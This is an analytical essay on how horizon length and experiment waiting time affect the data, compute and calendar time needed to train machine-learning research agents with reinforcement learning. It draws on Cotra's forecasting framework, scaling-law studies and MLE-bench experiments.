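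Discounting by the clock is a more direct way for delay to matter. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, each action takes one time step. A semi-Markov process allows an action to last for k steps. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) traces this approach to work from the 1990s. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the value of choosing a long-lasting action o in state s as

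Q(s, o) = E[R + γᵏ V(s′)]

R is the discounted reward that arrives during the action, V(s′) is the value of the state it leads to, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount factor γ applies once per time step, so a longer action reduces the weight on everything that follows it. If the designer discounted once per decision instead, γ would replace γᵏ, and the action's length would not affect the discount.

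Discounting per decision and discounting by clock time give the classifier agent's score very different weights. The agent issues six commands and then receives its score. With a factor of 0.99 per decision, the score has a weight of about 0.95 when the training algorithm evaluates the first command, however long the run takes. If the designer instead halves a reward's weight for each day of delay, the score's weight falls to 0.2 for a 200,000-second wait and to less than one ten-thousandth for a two-week wait.

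A low weight does not necessarily make learning harder. If every episode has the same wait and the score is the only reward, clock discounting multiplies all the rewards by 0.2. This shrinks both the difference between good and bad episodes and the random variation between them, and the designer can undo it by multiplying the rewards by five.

That doesn't work if the agent receives an immediate reward as well as the delayed score. Suppose it is rewarded for tidy code as soon as it finishes writing, and random variation in this reward is the main source of noise. Discounting makes the signal from the score five times weaker but leaves the noise unchanged, so the agent needs about 25 times as many episodes to learn which settings help as it would without discounting. If the discount's half-life were a month instead of a day, it would need only about 11% more.

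This seems to be an exception to the third premise, since a longer delay by itself increases the number of episodes. The designer can avoid it by discounting per decision or by choosing a longer half-life, but may have good reasons not to, because a result this week can be worth more than the same result next month. Clock discounting can also bias an agent towards quick experiments. However, the increase in episodes depends on the discount rate and the other rewards, and there is no reason to expect it to equal the ratio of waiting time to processing time.

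### The case for counting the wait

Cotra mentions the subjective time that an action's consequences take to play out. An experiment's score is one such consequence, which gives some support for counting the two days. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* also measures the horizon by how long the feedback takes.

A better argument starts from human researchers, whom Cotra uses as her guide. They don't stop thinking when they launch an experiment. They read related work, consider what a low score would mean and sometimes realise they made a mistake. At Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a researcher's brain performs 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP during the wait. Perhaps people can learn from a few experiments because they think so much about each one. An agent that processes 6,000 tokens and then stops might learn less from each score and need more of them.

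The reply to the argument from the definition rests on the word "subjective". A person who waits two days experiences two subjective days because their brain keeps running, but a model that isn't running processes nothing, so no subjective time passes for it. In *The Window is One Work Week*, the blogger prerat describes language models waiting for a user as "subjectively cryo-suspended" and suggests measuring their time by how much text they can handle at once. Treating a token as a word and assuming a human speaking rate of 150 words a minute, prerat estimates that 200,000 tokens amount to about 20 hours of subjective time. A model running at 50 tokens a second processes them in about an hour.

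Cotra's remark that the horizon could shrink when an agent acts only near the start of an episode also fits better with the reading that H excludes waiting time. If H included the wait, switching off the agent early could not shorten H, because the consequences would take just as long to arrive.

The argument about human researchers is harder to dismiss, because an agent that thinks less about each result may well need more results. But a developer could have the agent think more, and its token horizon would then include that thinking. To match a person who thought nonstop for the full two days, the agent would have to process about a million more tokens. H would then be roughly the same as under the calendar reading. At 100 tokens a second, this thinking would take less than three hours, and the agent could be idle for the remaining 53.

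## How the number of training examples depends on the horizon

Measuring the horizon in tokens settles the unit of H, but it doesn't show that an agent with ten times the token horizon needs ten times as much training. Training data rise in proportion to H almost by definition, but the relationship between the token horizon and H needs evidence. The classifier agent's 6,000 tokens gave an H of 1,200 subjective seconds on the assumption that each score counts as one data point, however long the episode behind it. H grows faster than the token horizon if the model learns less from each score in longer episodes, and more slowly if most of the difficulty of learning a task is unrelated to late feedback.

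### A test with handwritten digits

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested the relationship in a simple setting using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At each step the model sees a random digit, names it, and immediately gets a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. No digit depends on the one before, and there are no episodes.

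A model in this setting has no reason to look ahead. The researchers lengthened its horizon artificially by making the training algorithm credit each answer with all the rewards that came after it, weighted by a discount factor of

γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

The horizon in steps is h. With h at 1, γ is 0 and each answer gets credit only for its own reward. With h at 256, γ is about 0.992, and each answer also gets credit or blame for hundreds of later answers that it could not have affected. The experiments used ten values of h from 1 to 256, networks from 1/64 to 8 times a default size of just under 4 million parameters, and about 34 million training digits.

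The misplaced credit is pure noise, and its size is easy to work out. Adding up the discounted rewards gives a variance of ¼(h + 1/h − 2) times that of a single reward. The variance of each weight update is then approximately

V + W × (h + 1/h − 2)

V is the variance the task would have at a horizon of one step, and W reflects the noise from misplaced credit. Neither depends on the horizon, h. Using c times as many examples per update cancels a c-fold increase in variance, so the number of digits a model needs should be roughly a + b × h, where a and b are constants.

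Hilton and colleagues counted how many digits each model needed to reach 99% accuracy in training. The counts closely followed a relation of this form, though the fit was worse for large models and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, increasing h even reduced the number of digits needed, which they suspected was a tuning problem.

Because of the constant term, the number of examples needed grows less than proportionally with the horizon. Suppose a task needs (99 + h) million examples, which is 100 million at h = 1. Scaling that figure in proportion to h would predict 10 billion at h = 100, but the task would need only 199 million. At h = 10,000 the prediction would be a trillion, and the task would need about 10 billion. From there on, each tenfold increase in h requires nearly ten times as many examples, but the proportional estimate stays about a hundred times too high. It is unclear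 how large the constant is for realistic tasks.

Cotra's formula also treats H as a multiplier that doesn't affect the exponent α. To check something similar, the researchers estimated the best model size for a given amount of computation at each horizon. That size grows as a power of the computation. A longer horizon mainly shifted the curve, so a model of a given size needed more training, and they concluded that the horizon changes the multiplier but not the exponent.

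The researchers' fitted curves imply that going from h = 1 to h = 256 raises the computation that suits a million-parameter model only about fivefold. But the fitted exponent also fell, from 0.80 to 0.66. They attribute the fall to a measurement problem, because they had not trained their larger models for long enough at the longer horizons. Whether they are right matters because extending both fitted curves to Cotra's 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would make the increase about a thousandfold, which is more than proportionality predicts. They warn against relying on the exact fitted values, so the thousandfold figure is a reason to doubt the extrapolation but is too uncertain to use as an estimate.

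In the experiment, h counts the model's decisions, one per digit, and each decision takes a pass through the network. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the token horizon, not of waiting time. Nobody varied how long each digit took to arrive, and a pause between digits would not have changed the updates.

### Noise and sequence

In her interview with Filan, Cotra distinguished the horizon from noise because parallel samples can average noise away but can't shorten a sequence of dependent steps. In the digit experiment, though, the longer horizon increased the training required entirely by adding noise, which larger batches could average away. A longer horizon can therefore affect the amount of computation in the same way that noise does. The sequence still affects calendar time, because a developer with ten times as many chips can process ten times as many images at once, but an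 agent can't write its 6,000th token until it has written the first 5,999.

*How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?*, an online comment about missing scaling laws, uses a thought experiment that shows where proportionality comes from. An agent plays 1,000 games of noughts and crosses in a row and only then learns how many it won. The comment predicts that this would not be much harder than learning from single games. With the simple update rule given earlier, the agent would need about as many rewards as it would with single games. Each update uses 1,000 times as many moves, but the credit each move gets also depends on the results of 999 unrelated games, and the two effects cancel. Since each reward now takes 1,000 games, total computation is 1,000 times higher, as Cotra's formula predicts.

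Training compute can rise faster if the extra tokens contain nothing to learn. Suppose the classifier agent makes the same three changes but surrounds them with 54,000 tokens of irrelevant notes. The score still depends only on the three changes, but the update rule also makes the notes randomly more or less likely. If the tokens' contributions to the update are independent, the variance of the update rises about tenfold. The agent could then need ten times as many episodes, each ten times as long, which would take a hundred times as much compute. If the contributions all tend to push the weights in the same direction, the variance can grow as fast as the square of the length. Cotra's prediction that blank frames would double the compute needed to learn a game assumes that those frames add no such noise.

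### Proofs for small problems

Theorists have studied the same question in "tabular" problems, where the environment has few enough states for an algorithm to keep a separate record for each one. In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes an agent needs must grow at least as fast as some power of the number of steps in each episode. Wang, Du and colleagues disproved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). The number of episodes their algorithm needs grows only as a small power of the logarithm of the episode's length. Lengthening episodes from a thousand steps to a million would raise their bound by a factor of eight at most.

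The algorithm needs fewer episodes because it reuses experience. Each time the agent takes an action in a state, the algorithm records what happens next. It can then string these records together to simulate how a different strategy would have done, without running a new episode. There are an enormous number of strategies to check, but the number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies.

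Li, Wang and Yang removed even the logarithm in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). With the number of states and actions fixed, their algorithm needs the same number of episodes however long each one is, but that number grows exponentially with the number of states. Both proofs cap the total reward for an episode at 1, whatever its length, so that the same standard of accuracy applies to long and short tasks.

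Even if the number of episodes stays the same, making each one ten times as long means the agent takes ten times as many steps. Li and colleagues note that any algorithm needs a number of steps at least proportional to the horizon. If every step uses the same number of tokens, training computation still rises in proportion to episode length, as Cotra assumed. The theorems mainly rule out faster growth. The earlier proofs had allowed the number of episodes to grow at least in proportion to episode length as well, in which case total steps would have grown at least with the square of episode length.

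It is unclear how much of this carries over to large networks. The state of a language-model agent includes all the text in its context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 6,000-token texts has about 28,000 digits. The agent will almost never meet the same state twice, so it has no matching records to reuse, and a bound that grows with the number of states is useless. Networks still learn because they generalise between similar texts, which the proofs do not cover.

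### One reward for thousands of tokens

Developers often give language-model agents a single reward at the end of an episode. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives a tool-using agent 1 if it completes its task and 0 if it doesn't. A reward with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the agent succeeds 1% of the time, the reward carries about 0.08 bits on average. With 6,000 tokens per episode, the agent processes about 75,000 tokens for each bit. In ordinary text prediction, by contrast, every token has its own correct answer.

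The classifier agent's score is a number, so it can carry more information than a yes-or-no result, but chance limits how much. If luck and the agent's choices cause equal variation in scores, and both effects follow a bell curve, each score carries about half a bit of information about those choices.

*RAPID* (2025) treats the model's whole output as a single action with a single reward, so the horizon is always one decision, even though a longer output takes more computation to produce. Tokens are an imperfect measure of difficulty too. *Information-Time Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that two passages of equal length can contain very different amounts of relevant reasoning, and proposes measuring progress through a text by its information instead. This variation hardly affects the computation per episode, because a routine token takes about as much as a pivotal one, but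 it means that two agents with the same token horizon may need very different numbers of episodes.

Rare success can increase the number of training examples needed much more than noise does. *h1* (2025) analyses a model of a task in which the agent earns a reward only if it gets every step right. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 10-step task in about one attempt in three, a 50-step task in one in 190, and a 100-step task in one in 38,000. In this model, if the agent learns from the final reward alone, the number of attempts needed per update grows exponentially with the number of steps. The digit experiment gave a reward at every step, so it could not have shown this effect.

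Suppose the classifier agent got a reward only for beating the best known score, and managed that once in 190 attempts. It would learn very little from most failures. If we count only the successes as informative, its token horizon is 190 episodes long, and H is about 63 subjective hours instead of 20 minutes. That happens to be slightly more than the figure we get by counting the two-day wait, but the 63 hours would be the same if every experiment finished instantly.

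Intermediate rewards can remove most of this penalty. In the *h1* model, a reward for each correct step makes the number of attempts grow only as a power of the task's length, provided that progress on each step doesn't slow too sharply as the agent masters it. Starting with short tasks and lengthening them has the same effect. But it is hard to know which steps are correct. *RAPID* leaves out intermediate rewards, citing findings from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that it is hard to predict whether a partial answer is on the right track. This problem is probably worse in AI research. A quick test can show that an edit runs without errors, but not that it will improve the classifier.

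### Training on shorter tasks

One of Villalobos's two objections to horizon-based forecasts is that developers don't have to do most of their training on the long task. They can use a curriculum, which starts with easy versions of the task and works up to hard ones, or transfer skills from a different task. Using the long task's horizon in the formula would then overestimate the compute needed for training. In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, he suggests splitting training into phases, estimating each with its own horizon, and adding up the results. Language models are already trained in phases, with a horizon of one token when they predict text and a longer one when they later learn from human ratings.

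Villalobos's other objection is that horizons are hard to measure. A forecaster could fit scaling laws to the task itself, but this takes many carefully tuned training runs, and even OpenAI has made mistakes with such experiments. The forecaster could instead reason about how quickly feedback arrives, but nobody knows how to break a job like running a company into its shorter lessons. Villalobos still thinks it more likely than not that the number of data points should rise in proportion to a model's parameters, but he doubts that anyone can determine the multiplier. He calls his conclusion weak, and suggests keeping Cotra's broad range of horizons while giving more weight to the shorter ones.

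Recent experiments with agents support his point about curricula. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web-browsing agents with different fixed limits on the number of steps. Agents limited to five steps learned quickly but got worse as training continued. Longer limits helped on complicated sites that required exploration and made little difference on simpler ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, a fixed limit of 30 made the agents waste steps early in training, and raising the limit in stages worked better than keeping it fixed.

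*Long-MDR* (2026) describes a similar problem with agents that answer difficult questions by searching through text and images. In a run with a fixed limit of 75 turns, accuracy on held-out questions fell even as the training loss improved. The researchers therefore started with a lower limit and raised it as the agent became able to use the extra turns.

Zhang and colleagues also found that raising the limit on turns increased success rates only up to a point, while token use kept rising in proportion to the number of turns. Their method finds the length that 90% of recent successful attempts stayed within and moves the limit towards a point slightly above it. This saved up to 25% of the tokens in each training step.

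These experiments varied how many turns the developers allowed rather than how many the task required, so they are good evidence that the training horizon is partly a choice but weaker evidence about how much data a task with later feedback needs. The model also influences the horizon. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that a language model ends its own answer, so the length of an episode both results from training and affects it. Some developers penalise long answers for this reason. If training instead teaches the classifier agent to reason for twice as long before choosing its settings, its token horizon nearly doubles even though its task is the same.

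How far short tasks can replace long ones depends on whether the skills transfer. Cotra thought some would transfer naturally. For instance, a model that practises arithmetic on short numbers might learn rules that also work on much longer ones. *R-Horizon* (2025) is less encouraging. Reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy on problems from AIME24, an American mathematics competition, by 36.6 percentage points when it answered them singly, but by only 9.1 points when it had to solve two linked problems. Having to get both right would explain some of this gap, but does not seem to explain all of it. If the model's chances on the two problems were independent, the gain on pairs would have been at least 13 points, whatever its starting accuracy.

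### Scaling studies

To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to train language-model agents on tasks that differ only in the number of tokens between rewards. Most scaling studies instead measure how performance rises with total computation. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is performance after C units of computation, R₀ is performance at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Many common design choices, including data curricula, mainly changed B and had little effect on A.

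The curve has no term for the horizon, but it can be used to test whether the training required is proportional to the token horizon. If it is, doubling the horizon should double C_mid and leave A and B unchanged. If doubling the horizon also changes B, the extra training a long horizon requires depends on how good the agent has to be, and no single value of H can describe it.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this curve with a simpler one, in which performance rises with the logarithm of computation, and found that both fitted the data well. In mathematics, their predictions held up to about twice the computation used for the fit, but they were less reliable for coding and planning, which are closer to AI research. Cotra's forecast extrapolates much further, over many powers of ten. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model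 size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training computation, and noted that few such studies exist.

The effect of horizon length is hard to isolate, partly because lengthening a task usually changes something else. *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* gives several examples. Many arcade games keep resetting, so a longer game is a series of short ones. A stronger chess opponent may make games longer, but also makes them harder to win. Extra time can even make a task easier, since a grandmaster who loses a very fast game might win a slow one, with more chances to think and recover. The comment proposes small artificial worlds in which a reward depends on a sequence of moves whose length the experimenter can set. For realistic agents, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists a more basic open question, whether reliability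 on such tasks improves with scale.

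## How waiting slows and biases the training of research agents

The classifier agent's two-day wait adds no FLOP to its model's training, but it still takes two days. Training proceeds in rounds. The agent makes some attempts, the scores arrive, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights before the next attempts begin. If each round has to wait for the one before, a training run lasts about

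Run duration ≈ serial update steps × (model time + waiting time)

Model time is the time spent on the agent's reading and writing, about a minute for the classifier agent, plus the time spent updating the weights. With instant results and a quick weight update, 1,000 steps would take about 17 hours. With a 200,000-second wait in every step, they take 6.3 years, although the model performs the same computation.

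The figures below leave out model time and assume one experiment per episode.

| Waiting time | 1,000 serial steps | 100 serial steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.5 days | 8 hours |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 4 days |
| 24 hours | 2.7 years | 100 days |
| 90 days | 247 years | 25 years |

An agent that runs 20 experiments in a row before it receives a reward waits 20 times as long in each training step as one that runs a single experiment. Buying more machines lets a developer run more experiments at once, but a given experiment finishes sooner only if it can use the extra machines. The main question is therefore how many of the experiments have to run one after another.

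### Batches and the critical batch size

Filan raised a version of this problem with Cotra. If training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and the computer performs 10²⁰ a second, the run lasts about 300 years, so he wondered whether transformative AI might arrive decades after someone could first afford it. Cotra replied that training on many data points in parallel often works surprisingly well. A run with 100 million data points might process 100,000 at a time and need only 1,000 serial steps. If each data point required a one-hour experiment, running the experiments one by one would take about 11,000 years, but running them in batches of 100,000 would take about 42 days.

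Cotra thought this was reasonably likely to work for short and medium horizons and was unsure about long ones. If it fails for long ones, her later dates move back even further. She didn't examine the problem in depth because she cared most about the chance that transformative AI arrives soon.

A batch is the set of episodes behind one update. Each score gives only a noisy indication of how to change the model, and averaging over a batch cancels some of the noise. Larger batches therefore make each update more reliable, but once most of the noise is gone, adding episodes achieves little. The critical batch size, B_c, marks roughly where this happens. A common approximation is

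steps ≈ S_min × (1 + B_c / B)

B is the batch size, and S_min is the number of steps training would take if the updates had no noise. When B is far below B_c, doubling the batch size nearly halves the number of steps and barely changes the total number of episodes. At B_c, training takes 2 S_min steps. At ten times B_c, it takes 1.1 S_min steps but uses 5.5 times as many episodes as at B_c.

A long wait gives developers a reason to go beyond the critical batch size, B_c. Tripling the batch from B_c cuts the number of steps by a third and doubles the number of episodes, so the model's training computation doubles too. Waiting can therefore increase training computation, but only to a limited extent. A developer who starts at B_c can never save more than half the run's duration, so a hundredfold increase in episodes would make little sense.

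Noisier tasks have larger critical batch sizes. This is somewhat encouraging for long token horizons, because in the digit experiment described earlier, a longer horizon increased the amount of data needed entirely by adding noise. A long-horizon task might therefore need many more episodes but not many more serial steps, if the developer can run all those experiments at once.

Recent research agents have trained for far fewer than 1,000 steps. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 100 steps in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, and Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) used 200 steps of 64 episodes each in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*. Both teams started from existing language models and aimed for modest improvements, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many steps a transformative model would need.

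### Updating before every experiment has finished

The formula assumes that every experiment in a batch takes the same time. If some take longer, ordinary "synchronous" training has to wait for the slowest. Suppose a batch contains 64 experiments, and each has a 99% chance of taking one hour and a 1% chance of taking ten. The average experiment takes 1.09 hours. But 47% of batches contain at least one slow experiment, so the average step takes 5.3 hours.

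Asynchronous training avoids this delay. Workers run episodes continuously and queue the finished ones, and the training algorithm updates the model whenever the queue holds enough. Luo and colleagues train this way, as does *Frontis-MA1* (2026), a system for machine-learning engineering (building and tuning a model for a given dataset). Its experiments take minutes or hours, and its training algorithm uses each group of results as soon as that group is complete.

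Updates can now happen while experiments are running. If k updates happen during one experiment, the training run lasts about 1/k as long as the formula predicts. With 24-hour experiments and an update every hour, 1,000 updates take about 42 days instead of 2.7 years. But each score then comes from an attempt by a version of the model 24 updates old. To fit 1,000 updates into a year with 90-day experiments, the developer would have to train on attempts by versions about 250 updates old.

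Old attempts can mislead the training algorithm. Suppose the classifier agent usually sets the learning rate too low, and the scores show that a higher one works better. The algorithm raises the rate the agent tends to choose, but results from the old version keep arriving for another day. These results all point to a higher rate, so the algorithm may keep raising the agent's choice after the agent has corrected its mistake.

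The usual remedy is to weight old attempts by how likely the current model would be to make them. If the old model wrote a token with probability 20% and the current one would write it with probability 30%, the token counts 1.5 times. The exact weight for a whole attempt is the product of its tokens' weights. If each of 6,000 tokens has become 0.1% more likely, the product is about 400, and a few such attempts could outweigh the rest of the batch. Developers therefore often correct each token separately and limit or discard extreme weights, which makes training more stable but the correction less exact.

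Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, tested how much such a correction helps. Their agent works on past contests from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, and can run many experiments in the 12 hours allowed for each contest. If every update had to wait for a full 12-hour attempt, 1,000 updates would take 500 days. They instead update the model using individual experiments as they finish, and give one reward to everything the agent wrote since the previous result. They multiply each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of its current probability to its old one, and drop tokens whose ratio falls outside set limits.

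The test was MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 Kaggle competitions, scored by how often the agent's entry would have won a medal. The model won medals 62.1% of the time before reinforcement learning, 65.2% after training without the correction and 72.7% after training with it. Leaving out the correction removed about 70% of the gain. The percentages are consistent with 66 attempts, three per competition, so the difference between the two trained models is only about five medals. Measuring how much harm remains after the correction would require another run that learned only from up-to-date attempts.

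Rewarding each experiment separately also shortens the token horizon. Du and colleagues tried two methods that rewarded only the outcome of the whole attempt, and these scored 56.1% and 60.6%, lower than the model had scored before reinforcement learning. The methods differed in other ways too, so the shorter horizon may not explain the whole gap. But with separate rewards, the agent receives a low reward for a failed experiment even if it learns something from the failure that leads to a medal three experiments later.

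### Why quick experiments crowd out slow ones

Waiting can also change what an agent learns to do. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Kaggle tasks. The agent writes a short plan and a program in one go. The program trains a model and makes predictions, and the reward is the predictions' score. One task was to predict which requests for free pizza on an online forum would succeed. With an ordinary distributed training system, the agent settled on logistic regression, a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64 (chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1). With the researchers' improved training method, the agent found a program that took 115 seconds and scored 0.66.

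Yang and colleagues explain the preference for quick programs with an example of two actions. In a training period of length T, the number of finished runs of an action is about

n ≈ π × T / Δt

Here π is the probability that the agent chooses the action and Δt is how long it takes. Each finished run contributes to the update, so quick actions contribute more often. The researchers multiply each contribution by Δt, which cancels the division. (In practice they also divide by the average duration in the batch, to keep the updates from becoming too large.)

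Suppose the agent chooses equally often between a quick program that takes one minute and scores 0.64 and a slow one that takes ten minutes and scores 0.66. By the formula, 600 minutes of running time give these results:

| | Quick program | Slow program |
|---|---|---|
| Finished runs | 300 | 30 |
| Push towards the program, unweighted (runs × score) | 192 | 19.8 |
| Push towards the program, weighted (runs × score × minutes) | 192 | 198 |

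Without weighting, the update strongly favours the quick program even though it scores lower. With weighting, it slightly favours the slow one.

The example probably overstates the effect of the extra runs, because most training methods first subtract a baseline such as the average score. Measured against the average over all 330 runs, about 0.642, quick runs count as slightly worse and slow runs as better, so both push the agent towards the slow program. The surplus of quick runs only weakens that push, to about a third of its strength with 165 runs of each. Yang and colleagues also used a baseline, a learned one. If it was reasonably accurate, the number of runs alone doesn't explain why the agent settled on sub-second programs.

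The formula also assumes that the workers spend half their time on each program. If each worker instead chooses a program, runs it to the end and then chooses again, it finishes about 55 runs of each in 600 minutes. The counts then need no correction, and multiplying by duration would give slow programs ten times too much weight.

Time limits are a more likely source of bias, since slow programs are more likely to hit them. Another is the researchers' procedure of starting more programs than they need and updating the model once enough have finished. If they start 256 programs, half of them quick, and wait for 128, the quick ones all finish first and the batch contains no slow programs. Duration weighting can't help then, because there are no slow runs to weight more heavily. It can help when running times vary enough for a few slow programs to finish early.

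In the experiments, weighting led the agent to slower and better methods, such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Average running time still fell as training went on. The comparison with and without weighting includes running times but not scores for every task, so it is unclear how much the weighting contributed to the final results.

Those results cover 12 of the 75 competitions in the full MLE-bench. Yang and colleagues chose tasks where the untrained model could produce at least one valid solution in 128 tries. They trained a separate copy of the model on each task, which took one to three days on eight GPUs. For comparison, they used existing results from larger models running in AIDE, a program that prompts a model to write and revise solutions, for 24 hours or, with GPT-4o, 100 hours. The trained model did best on 8 of the 12 tasks and beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet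 by 22% on average. Four of the tasks show how much the results varied:

| Task | Qwen2.5-3B, untrained, in AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AIDE | GPT-4o in AIDE, 100 hours | Qwen2.5-3B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza requests (higher is better) | 0.589 | 0.627 | 0.638 | 0.663 |
| Essay scoring (higher is better) | 0.331 | 0.794 | 0.759 | 0.746 |
| Matching patent phrases (higher is better) | 0.065 | 0.805 | 0.588 | 0.527 |
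| Identifying leaves (lower is better) | 0.884 | 0.436 | 0.846 | 0.124 |

The comparison favours the trained model. Its reward was the official grader's score on the test data, and the reported result is the best of 128 samples scored by the same grader. Agents on MLE-bench normally have to pick a submission without seeing test scores. The larger models in the comparison are also far behind current ones.

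A preference for quick experiments can be reasonable. In the time the 115-second program takes, an agent could try more than 100 sub-second programs, and one of them might do better. A designer who wants fast progress might deliberately favor quick experiments, as with the clock-time discounting discussed earlier. The problem is that time limits and update rules can create this preference without the designer intending it.

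### Giving every experiment the same time limit

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed differences in duration by giving every experiment the same training time. In one of their two settings, a language model with 30 billion parameters proposes ways to improve the training of a much smaller one. An automated system turns each idea into code and trains the small model for 25 minutes on eight GPUs. Each update uses 128 ideas, tested in parallel on 1,024 GPUs. The 68 updates therefore took at least 28 hours of experiment time. Running the same 8,704 experiments one after another would have taken about five months.

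The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best idea in each round did not improve. The reward is one divided by the small model's error, or zero for a failed run. The original training program would have earned about 0.307, so the average proposal still scored below it. The agent also came to rely on two simple ideas. One replaces a standard component of the network with a similar one, and the other averages several saved copies of the weights. These made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 at the end.

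All the training runs had the same time limit, so speed can't explain this loss of variety. Si and colleagues found that ideas that followed longer reasoning were more likely to fail when executed, and they suspect that the agent learned to prefer short reasoning and simple ideas that reliably work. Its reasoning became much shorter during training, which also shortened its token horizon. Yang and colleagues' agent may have learned a similar preference for simple ideas, because a simple logistic regression is easy to write correctly as well as quick to run.

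The researchers had more success when they left the weights unchanged and showed stronger models the results of earlier rounds, asking for new ideas or variations on the good ones. Within ten rounds of 80 ideas, Claude 4.5 Opus found a way to train the small model to a fixed standard in 19.7 minutes instead of 35.9. The best human solution took 2.1 minutes. Ten rounds involve only ten waits, so the search would take about ten days even with 24-hour experiments. But the model learns nothing lasting from it, and two of the three models tested soon stopped finding better ideas.

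The ideas also might not work on larger models, which Si and colleagues did not test. An agent that sees only 25-minute runs might learn to favour changes that speed up early training but do little for a month-long run.

### Shrinking the datasets

Zhou and colleagues made the experiments shorter. They object to asynchronous training because it learns from outdated versions of the model, and they consider ordinary training on full-size machine-learning tasks too slow. They argue that most of the running time comes from the size of the datasets. Cutting down existing datasets would make the old leaderboards useless as a standard, so they had language models generate new tasks based on 60 real competitions. For instance, a task to identify animals in photographs became one to classify road damage in blurred images.

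The real tasks have about 4 million examples on average, while the 848 generated training tasks have between 50 and 200 each. The smaller datasets cut the average running time of a program from 196 seconds to 14. If an agent runs a program on each of its 20 permitted turns, the waiting time per episode falls from about 65 minutes to 5. Over 100 training steps, the total wait falls from about four and a half days to eight hours. These totals are based on average running times, but synchronous training has to wait for the slowest episode in each batch, so the actual waits would be longer.

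The researchers then tested the agents on the 22 full-size competitions in MLE-bench Lite, using three programs to manage the agents' work. ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, was the one used in training. The table shows the percentage of competitions in which each agent won a medal.

| Model size | Managing program | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | ReAct | 13.6% | 22.7% |
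| 14 billion | ReAct | 18.2% | 22.7% |
| 14 billion | AIDE | 27.3% | 31.8% |
| 14 billion | AIRA | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| 30 billion | ReAct | 13.6% | 27.3% |
| 30 billion | AIDE | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 30 billion | AIRA | 18.2% | 27.3% |

Some of what the agents learned on tiny datasets clearly carried over to large ones. But each competition is worth 4.5 percentage points, so most of the gains come from one to three extra medals, and the largest model gained nothing with AIDE. Zhou and colleagues also trained models to imitate Claude 4.5 Sonnet's attempts at the 60 full-size tasks. With ReAct, these models won medals in 13.6%, 18.2% and 22.7% of competitions, from smallest to largest, which is less than the agents trained on tiny datasets. But the researchers had no agent trained by reinforcement learning on full-size tasks, so we don't know how much shrinking the data hurts performance. Good methods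 for 150 examples often differ from good methods for 4 million. For example, a large neural network may do badly on the small dataset and best on the large one.

Shrinking the data didn't entirely remove the bias against slow programs either. During training, the researchers excluded any attempt whose program ran for more than 90 seconds. The agent was therefore not penalised for slow programs, but it could never learn that one was worth running.

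Gains can also shrink when the test differs from the training tasks in other ways. Luo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on shopping, coding, web research and machine-learning tasks together. Its success rate on new machine-learning tasks from the same collection rose from 10.2% to 38.3%, but its medal count on MLE-bench Lite rose only from zero to one.

### Learning from records and predictions

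An agent can also learn from experiments that have already finished. In *AceGRPO*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that a single step in machine-learning engineering can take minutes or hours, and they consider training on whole attempts impractical. They save every program the agent runs and start a new, shorter task from it. If the program crashed, the task is to repair it, and if it worked, the task is to improve its score. The agent makes one change, runs the program and receives a reward. For an agent that would normally run 20 one-hour experiments in a row, this cuts the wait before each update from 20 hours to one.

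Cai and colleagues choose starting points where the agent still has something to learn. Apart from a cap on the spread, each one's priority is

priority = standard deviation of recent rewards × (1 − average reward)

If two attempts from the same starting point earn 0.2 and 0.8, the starting point's priority is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. If all attempts fail or all succeed equally well, the priority is zero, because the training algorithm can't use equal scores to favor one attempt over another. The method raised the model's medal rate on MLE-bench Lite by about 24 percentage points. It still needs a new experiment for every new attempt, and it rewards an edit only for immediate improvement, even if the edit would lead to gains later.

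Supervised training on old records requires no new experiments. The model learns to imitate successful attempts, and all the experiments behind them can run in parallel before training begins. With enough machines, 26,000 one-hour experiments would take an hour. *Frontis-MA1* uses 26,259 such examples: 17,245 complete solutions and 9,014 steps that repaired, improved or combined earlier programs. Together with reinforcement learning, this training raised its medal rate from 39.4% to 60.6%.

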